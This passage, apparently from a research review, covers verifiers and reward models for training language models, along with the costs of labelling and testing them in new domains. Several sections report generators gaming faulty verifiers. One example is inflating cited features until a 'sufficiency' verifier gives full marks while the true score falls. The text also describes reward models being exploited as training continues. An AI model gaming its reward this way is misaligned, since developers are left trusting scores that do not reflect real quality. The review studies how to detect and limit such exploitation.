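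The researchers trained the verifier on the original generator's responses and then used it to train the generator, with a penalty for drifting from the original. Their charts show that the verifier was much less accurate on the trained generator's responses than on the original generator's. When they made the original responses less varied, the verifier became more accurate on those responses but remained inaccurate on the trained generator's. A developer who tested the verifier only on the original generator's responses would have seen it improve, even though it had become easier to exploit.

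Training with the true reward worked better than training with the verifier at every response length, and Setlur and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the verifier's errors. When the responses varied least, training the generator to imitate correct solutions, without any verifier, worked better than reinforcement learning with the trained verifier. The problem is too simple for the size of these effects to be a good guide to language models in use, but the experiment provides one of the few direct measurements of the same verifier before and after training.

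### Which errors do the damage

Researchers can rarely check every output during training, so they usually have to infer from later tests how much damage a flawed verifier did. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task that a program can grade exactly. In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and where the data is going. The generator has to explain the decision by citing the features that determined it.

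The true score is the F1 score of the cited features, with small deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Suppose three features determine the decision and the generator cites those three plus five others. Its recall is 1, its precision is 3/8 and its F1 score is 0.55. A "sufficiency" verifier gives this explanation full marks because it checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so the generator can score well with this verifier by citing nearly every feature.

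The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against the exact score and against several faulty verifiers. Before this training, the generator's true score on unfamiliar rules was 0.73. Where the table gives two numbers, each comes from a separate training run.

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.67, 0.64 |
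| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the decision is right | 0.71 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time, at random | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Has one access rule missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Language model extracts the citations | 0.87 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score on the unfamiliar rules reached 0.94 while the true score fell to 0.67. The number of features cited rose from about 6 to 7.5. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because almost every explanation already stated the right decision. These explanations all got the same score, so the generator learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

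The verifier with a missing rule did little harm because it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. The language model that extracted citations also ranked explanations well, and training with it worked as well as training with the exact score. This result is encouraging for domains where a language model is the only practical verifier, but it comes from a single run, and finding the features in an explanation is easier than judging whether an argument is sound.

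Arunkumar and colleagues found that, for a given rate of ranking errors, verifiers that overrate outputs did about twice as much damage as verifiers that underrate them. They also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics in which wrongly rejecting answers did more harm than wrongly accepting them. The verifier errors in that experiment were random, which may explain the difference, because a generator can learn to make mistakes that pass only if the verifier consistently accepts a particular kind.

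Training with the sufficiency verifier instead of the exact score lowered performance by 0.22 points in the original setup, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points in ten further runs with other software and models. The loss was statistically clear in seven of those ten runs.

The researchers then switched from made-up access rules to real ones published for cloud software. The generator trained with the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.97, which they describe as damage that survived the change of domain. However, its precision was 0.70, the same as before it trained with any verifier, and its F1 score of 0.78 was the highest of all the versions tested, so citing extra features evidently does little harm on these rules. The result is better evidence that a habit learned from a faulty verifier can spread to new tasks than that it does harm there.

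Where no exact score exists, Wan and colleagues suggest comparing the generator before and after training with a panel of other verifiers that played no part in the training. They propose reporting

panel's gain / training verifier's gain.

If the training verifier's average score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.06, the ratio is 0.2, so only a fifth of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's scores. But even unrelated models often make the same mistakes, and if the panel shares the training verifier's errors, its scores will also rise when the outputs haven't improved. Labelling a sample of outputs from both the original and the trained generator costs more but measures the verifier's error directly.

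### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks every output correctly can train a generator slowly. Reinforcement learning works by comparing outputs, so it is slow when the outputs the generator is likely to write get similar scores.

Suppose a generator usually writes one of four equally likely answers to a question. One reward model scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Another scores them 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52, because it gives very high and very low scores only to answers that this generator almost never writes. Both rank the four answers the same way, but the variance of the scores is 0.1 for the first model and 0.00025 for the second.

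Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the generator by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

In the example, the variance is 400 times smaller for the second model, so this minimum is about seven times larger. None of this affects best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

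The variance of the reward depends on the generator as well as the reward model. For example, a problem might have two good solutions, one algebraic and one geometric, and a reward model might give a high score only to the algebraic one. A generator that sometimes writes the algebraic solution can learn quickly from this reward model, but one that writes only the geometric solution gets nearly the same low score every time and learns almost nothing, even if it started out equally good. A proof based on this kind of construction shows that the best reward model for one generator can be a poor one for another, although it assumes a simplified generator that stores a separate probability for every output.

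They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the generator's outputs and other models' outputs. They also made a compressed version of the true reward that kept its rankings but reduced the differences between scores. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with the true reward and its compressed version, which both rank outputs perfectly.

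| Reward model | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the generator's outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on other models' outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True reward, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The compressed reward improved the generator much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training questions, one of the trained reward models improved the generator more than even the true reward did. This advantage disappeared with longer training. Gains from trained reward models level off sooner than gains from the true reward, and can reverse as the generator starts to exploit the models' errors.

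The first three rows also show the effect of response shift. Training the reward model on other models' outputs instead of the generator's own lowered its accuracy on the generator's outputs by 7 points and halved the reward variance. It also raised accuracy on other models' outputs by 13 points, so a standard benchmark, which consists of other models' outputs, would have ranked the reward model least suited to this generator highest. Reward models of that kind worked poorly for training and tended to be exploited.

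Across the six reward models, variance correlated with the true improvement after one pass (0.83), while average accuracy correlated negatively (−0.40). The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the six include the compressed reward, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best (0.94). Six models are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

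High variance in a reward model's scores is not enough either. Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models to train several generators from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, and the best reward model differed between generators. The reward model that was least accurate on a standard benchmark had the highest variance for every generator. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but the true reward did not rise to match.

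### Reward models built from a different base model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, tended to produce worse generators when used for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark and identified a mismatch between the reward model and the generator as one possible reason.

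The study first used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and found a strong correlation (0.87) between the reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers. It then used 17 reward models to train the same generator. Beyond a moderate level, a better benchmark score made almost no difference to the results of training. Four reward models built on versions of Tulu 3 8B had benchmark scores ranging from 60.0 to 68.7, and training with them raised the generator's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to between 59.5 and 60.4.

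Reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher on the benchmark, up to 72.8, and worked well for selection. But when Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu generator with reward models from this different starting point, the results were significantly worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models brought no improvement. Changing the drift penalty did not close the gap.

Both models were built from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and differ only in their later training, so the mismatch mattered even within one model family. Reward models built on a later version of Tulu, which had already been through reinforcement learning, still worked well. The researchers tested only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the generator, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward model from an unrelated family would do even worse.

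A mismatch in questions also hurt, though less. Reward models trained only on the Skywork dataset did worse when the generator trained on questions from Tulu's dataset. This form of question shift again did far less harm in selection than in training.

The experiment does not show why the base model matters so much. One possible cause is low reward variance. Another is that reward models slightly favour outputs from the model they were built on, as the same researchers found when they compared how different reward models ranked eight models' answers. A reward model built on Llama might pull the Tulu generator towards Llama's style without making its answers better. The researchers advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own generator, instead of using the published reward model. A developer with many generators would have to train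 a new reward model for each.

### Updating the verifier during training

A developer can also keep retraining the verifier as the generator changes. Unusual mistakes become easier to find as they spread. In the numerical example, 1,000 labelled outputs would include about 10 of them at the start and about 157 in round 10. If retraining then taught the verifier to accept only 10 percent of these mistakes, their share of outputs would fall from 16 to 2 percent in the next round.

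Prover-verifier games are designed to find these mistakes. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the "sneaky" prover gives the verifier convincing but wrong solutions of the kind that ordinary training might later produce. This method requires an answer key to establish which solutions are wrong, and it protects only against tricks that the sneaky prover can find.

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a proof-writing model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. Its developers alternated between training a verifier and training the proof generator, without using a deceptive prover. The verifier first learned from experts' grades to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 and to list their faults. Because a verifier can predict the right grade while inventing the faults, a second checker, the meta-verifier, judges whether the listed faults are real. The developers then used the verifier's scores to train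 the generator.

As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to grade. The developers ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to check any faults it reported, and trained the next verifier on the resulting labels. This process replaced human grading in the final rounds. Using a large amount of computation, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

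That result shows that the whole procedure can work on proofs, which have no final answer to check. It doesn't show how much updating the verifier contributed. With automatic labelling, a faulty proof enters the next training set as correct if every run of the verifier misses the same fault. Running the verifier more often helps only with faults that it sometimes catches.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary debate experiments, critics that did not keep training were no help, which suggests that a fixed verifier would have done worse. But Mohsin and colleagues' code verifier showed that joint training doesn't necessarily limit a verifier to working with the model it was trained alongside.

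### What a guarantee would require

Balcan and colleagues define two kinds of verifier, simple and trustable. A trustable verifier accepts no faulty reasoning, whatever its source, and only this kind keeps its guarantee when a generator changes its steps until the verifier accepts something. The table compares the two versions of this guarantee with the guarantee for a simple verifier. H is again the number of candidate verifiers.

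| Guarantee | Training data | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right on reasoning from a fixed distribution | Correct and faulty solutions, with the first faulty step marked | Grows with ln H |
| For most questions, accepts the reference solutions and nothing faulty | Questions, each with its few reference solutions | Grows with ln H |
| For most questions, accepts most correct solutions and nothing faulty | Questions, each with one correct solution chosen at random | Grows with H |

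The second guarantee is easy to obtain because the reference solutions also show what to reject. Any step that does not continue one of them counts as wrong. The verifier may therefore reject a valid proof that differs from the reference solutions. Using this verifier as a reward would train the generator to reproduce those solutions, with no credit for finding a new one.

For the third guarantee, the learner keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the correct solutions it has seen, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. If the right verifier is among the candidates, this rule never accepts faulty reasoning, because the right verifier would reject it. But the rule may also reject many correct solutions. If each of a million candidates wrongly rejects a different correct solution, the combined verifier rejects each of those solutions until it appears in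 the training data, which is why the number of examples needed can grow with H.

Setlur and colleagues use a similar idea in their theory. They keep all the verifiers that fit the labelled data reasonably well and train the generator to do well under the one that scores it lowest. On outputs that the data barely cover, the verifiers disagree and the lowest score is low, so the generator gains nothing by drifting towards those outputs. In their experiments, however, they used a single trained verifier and a drift penalty.

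Such strictness can also stop a generator from learning. If a cautious verifier rejects everything the generator currently writes, every output gets the same score and the reward variance is zero. The verifier that accepted every explanation with the right decision caused the same problem by giving all those explanations the same score.

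## What a new domain costs

A new domain does not always need a new verifier, but it does need some labelled examples, at least to check whether the old verifier still works. The costs are labelled training examples, computing power, and a labelled test sample. In the published cases, computing costs little, and the main expense is expert time for writing questions with known answers and labelling the test sample reliably.

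### Pricing one subject

Zeng and colleagues used 84,098 machine-labelled solutions and 5,750 benchmark questions for VersaPRM, the verifier that helped in law where mathematics checkers had not. That is about 6,000 solutions and 410 questions per subject.

A team starting in a subject without such a benchmark would have to pay for the questions. The table estimates the cost for one subject, assuming an expert charges $100 an hour, takes an hour to write and check a question with its answer, and takes 10 minutes to judge a solution. The price of machine labels comes from *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a cost of $20.15 for GPT-4o to reason through and judge 6,122 answers.

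| Item | Quantity | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with answers, written by experts | 410 | $41,000 |
| Solution labels from a language model | 6,000 | $20 |
| The same labels from experts | 6,000 | $100,000 |
| Training run, at $2 per GPU-hour | 4.5 hours | $9 |
| Test sample labelled by experts | 1,230 outputs | $20,500 |

The training time comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter verifier on one GPU using 1,000 examples. VersaPRM used far more examples, and marking steps takes more text than GPT-4o's verdicts did, so both machine costs are probably too low. But even if they were ten times higher, they would come to less than $300.

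The accuracy of machine labels seems to depend on showing the labelling model the correct answer. When Zeng and colleagues withheld both the answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement with the original labels fell from 83 to 7 percent on solutions marked sound, but only from 70 to 62 percent on those marked faulty. The model seems to have started rejecting nearly everything, including sound solutions.

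The researchers removed the answer and the definitions together, so the test does not show which mattered more. But definitions take little effort to write, and a team can reuse them for every question. If the answer made most of the difference, a shortage of known answers would limit a team more than a shortage of labels or computing power.

Models can supply some of the answers too. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B write 382,920 graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics, then answer each one eight times. They accepted an answer only if at least five attempts agreed. This and other filters left 248,748 problems. Training on them raised a small model's score on a separate benchmark from 11.3 to 29.7 percent, so enough of the answers were right to be useful. But the method works only where a model can already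 solve most of the problems, and it misses mistakes that the model makes repeatedly, which are the ones a developer most needs a verifier to catch.

### Seventy verifiers or one

Suppose a company uses five generators in 14 subjects, which makes 70 combinations. The table shows how many labelled solutions the company would need at VersaPRM's rate of 6,000 per verifier and subject.

| Arrangement | Verifiers to train | Labelled solutions | Combinations to test |
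|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier for each generator and subject | 70 | 420,000 | 70 |
| One for each subject, shared by all generators | 14 | 84,000 | 70 |
| One for everything | 1 | 84,000 | 70 |

Every row has 5,750 questions because all the generators can answer the same ones, so adding a new generator costs much less than adding a new subject. If the answers already exist, labeling 6,000 new solutions might cost $20 to $200. At that price, retraining could be worthwhile even for a gain of about 4 points, like the one Singh and colleagues' judges made on olympiad mathematics.

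A verifier that covers every subject might need fewer than 84,000 solutions. Zeng and colleagues also trained a verifier on a smaller mixture, with about 500 solutions per subject, and outside mathematics it performed better than one trained on an equally large set of mathematics solutions. They did not measure how performance in a subject such as law depends on the number of law examples, which a buyer would most want to know.

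Sharing a verifier does not reduce the amount of testing needed. At 1,230 outputs per combination, the company would have to label 86,100 test outputs, more than the shared verifier's training set contains. Having experts label them would cost about $1.4 million. A company that could not afford this might start with its strongest generator and the subjects furthest from the training data, where the earlier results suggest a verifier is most likely to fail.

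An existing reward model may be enough to train a generator. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 chat prompts, using a general reward model that was never given a correct answer. Qwen3-4B then averaged 46 percent in mathematics and science and 69 percent on code. Training it on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker instead gave 45 and 72 percent.

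Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. An earlier project that collected questions with checkable answers from many fields used 230,000 prompts and about 1,500 GPU-hours to reach similar scores in mathematics and code. But the 24 GPU-hours do not include the earlier work of collecting the large set of human preferences behind the general reward model, and the benchmarks did not include subjects such as law.

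### Comparing with a known answer

Verifiers that compare responses with a known answer should transfer between subjects more easily than those that judge the reasoning, because they need less knowledge of the subject. For the car sold by letter, the reference answer might be that the parties have had a contract since Monday. If a response concludes that posting the acceptance bound them both, the verifier has to recognise that the two statements agree, but it doesn't need to know the rule about posted acceptances, because the reference answer already reflects it.

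*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives some idea of how much seeing the answer helps a verifier. On 104,160 solutions to competition mathematics problems, a verifier that saw the answer had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.871 for one that did not. The two verifiers were different models with different instructions, so the answer may not explain the whole gap.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* describes a verifier for many subjects whose developers did not pay people to label responses. Qwen2.5-72B judged 160,000 responses against reference answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its verdicts. The questions came from school mathematics and college exams in at least 48 subjects. Qwen2.5-72B's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a kappa above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the other subjects, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.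 Two models can make the same mistake, but the 2026 version of the paper reports high agreement between strong models and people.

The developers then used the small verifier to reward generators during training on two collections of questions that were new to the verifier. These generators scored 39.8 and 44.0 percent, compared with 29.4 and 33.9 percent for generators trained with a rule-based checker. These scores are only indirect evidence of the verifier's accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B also seems to have graded the generators' answers. Because the small verifier was trained on its outputs, the grading could miss errors that both models make.

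To test verifiers directly, Chen and colleagues trained xVerify models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 43,204 examples, based on 15 generators' answers to questions from 17 datasets. They then tested the models on answers from 19 generators, four of them new, to questions from seven new datasets. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 97.3 to 96.2 percent, but its F1 score in mathematics fell from 95.7 to 86.2. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, and its score also fell, from 95.3 to 87.9, so most of the drop probably came from harder cases rather than a failure to transfer.

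Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave xVerify a harder test in *VerifyBench*, with expert-level questions and long responses from QwQ-32B, one of the generators missing from its training data. The 9-billion-parameter version judged 96 percent of answers correctly in chemistry, 94 percent in physics and 90 percent in biology, but only 83 percent in mathematics, even though its training data included plenty of mathematics. The four xVerify models in the test accepted only 54 to 65 percent of the correct mathematical answers.

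One likely reason is that a mathematical answer can take many equivalent forms. Aggarwal and colleagues studied such answers, including equations, matrices and piecewise functions. They collected cases where a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, and people settled 168 of them. The rule-based checker was right in only 6 percent of those.

Aggarwal and colleagues report results for nine model-based verifiers, although they give the number as 13 in their text. Four verifiers fine-tuned for such comparisons agreed with people in 82 to 92 percent of cases, and five general models that were only prompted agreed in 92 to 95 percent. Even Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did about as well as the best fine-tuned verifier, which had 32 billion parameters. A team may therefore not need to train this kind of verifier. However, the study does not show that fine-tuning makes verifiers worse,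 because it did not test any model both before and after fine-tuning.

The choice of verifier mattered much more in training. The table shows the average benchmark score of Qwen3-4B-Base after training with each verifier on two sets of questions. Its score before training was 13.3.

| Verifier used as the reward | Agreement with people | Mostly numerical answers | Complex mathematical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
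| Rule-based checker | 6% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters | 83% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt | 95% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

All three verifiers worked about equally well when the answers were numerical, but when the answers were complex, training with the fine-tuned verifier made the generator worse. A new answer format may be a bigger change for a reference-based verifier than a new subject. A team moving from mathematics to accounting might have little trouble if the answers are still numbers, but a team moving from arithmetic to algebra might need a stronger verifier.

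Some of this checking does not need a language model. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system built from 5,000 examples, in which small programs check recurring kinds of answer. The system calls GPT-5.4 Mini only when no program can decide.

A reference-based verifier can also help train a second verifier for questions that have no reference answer. A team with 410 answered questions can sample thousands of solutions to them, label each solution with the first verifier, and train the second on those labels without showing it the reference answers.

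### Fewer labels

Where no model can label steps reliably, a team can reduce the number of expert labels it needs. Khalifa and colleagues' ThinkPRM, for example, beat a score-only verifier in physics and code after training on only 1,000 written checks. At 10 minutes per solution, an expert could label 1,000 solutions for about $17,000, compared with $100,000 for the 6,000 in the table of costs. That estimate assumes the method works as well in the new subject as it did in mathematics.

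Versions trained on 65,000 written checks did better than those trained on 1,000, but the step labels also mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues kept every check with a correct final verdict, even if its verdicts on individual steps were wrong, they had 128,000 examples but got a clearly worse verifier. A team with only final answers could therefore not expect the same savings.

Running ThinkPRM offsets part of the saving, because it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, while a score-only verifier writes none. Choosing among 32 solutions to each of 10,000 questions takes 320,000 checks, or about a billion tokens at 3,000 tokens each. Written checks therefore suit work with few outputs and expensive experts, such as legal opinions, better than a service that checks millions of answers a day.

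A rubric replaces some of the labelled examples with written criteria. For the question about the car, an expert might require the response to say that the contract was formed when the acceptance was posted, and to explain why Tuesday's withdrawal came too late. A language model then checks each criterion separately. The expert has to write new criteria for each question, but they work for responses from any generator.

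*Rubricon* (2026) compares the verdicts of four models with those of experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. GPT-5 mini did best, and its verdicts across eight runs agreed with one another on 97.2 percent of the criteria. But a model can be consistently wrong, so a team would still need some expert verdicts to check the model's accuracy.

General criteria take less work to write than criteria for individual questions, because one set can serve every subject, as Zeng and colleagues' definitions did. But a criterion for one question can state the relevant law or chemistry, which the model has to supply itself when the criterion is as general as "the step is correct".

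### How large a test has to be

To find out whether a verifier still works in a new subject, a team mainly needs its false acceptance rate there. The number of wrong outputs required is

1.96² × f × (1 − f) / m²,

where f is the expected rate, m is the acceptable margin of error and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a rate near 20 percent and a margin of 5 points, that is 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or 246 wrong outputs. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

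These must be wrong outputs, and the team can identify them only by labelling. A stronger generator produces fewer of them, so the team has to label more outputs to find enough, which makes the test more expensive.

| Generator accuracy | Outputs to label for 246 wrong ones |
|---|---|
| 30% | 352 |
| 80% | 1,230 |
| 95% | 4,920 |

A large test can still contain too few wrong answers to measure error rates precisely. Li and colleagues describe about 1,000 human-labelled answers per subject, but judging from their physics scores, 876 of the 997 physics answers were correct and only 121 were wrong. A rate near 20 percent measured on those 121 has a margin of error of about 7 points. Accuracy is also misleading when most answers are correct. A verifier that accepted every physics answer would be 88 percent accurate, slightly better than the 87 percent that Qwen2.5-7B scored in one of the tests.

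Several outputs for the same question count for less than the same number of outputs for different questions, because a verifier that misses a mistake once will often miss it again. If each question supplies k wrong outputs and the verifier's verdicts on them have a correlation of r, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × r.

With four wrong outputs per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the test needs about 467 wrong outputs instead of 246.

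Showing that the rate has changed takes more data than measuring it once. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent, a team needs about 290 wrong outputs each from the old subject and the new one. For a rise from 20 to 25 percent, it needs about 1,090 from each. Many of the tests in earlier sections were too small to detect a change of that size.

The test set also needs better labels than the training set does. Suppose a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct outputs and 20 percent of wrong ones, but 30 percent of the outputs labelled wrong are correct, about the error rate that Zeng and colleagues found in their training labels. If the verifier's errors are independent of the labelling errors, the measured false acceptance rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90, or 41 percent, about twice the true rate. The team would conclude that the verifier had failed to transfer,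 when labelling errors had caused the increase. This is a reason to have experts label the test set even if a model labels everything else.

A team that only wants to know how far it can trust the outputs its verifier accepts can save money by labeling just a random sample of those outputs. If about 95 percent of them are correct, 457 labels give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. However, the share of accepted outputs that are correct also depends on the generator's accuracy, so the team would have to repeat the test whenever it changed generators.
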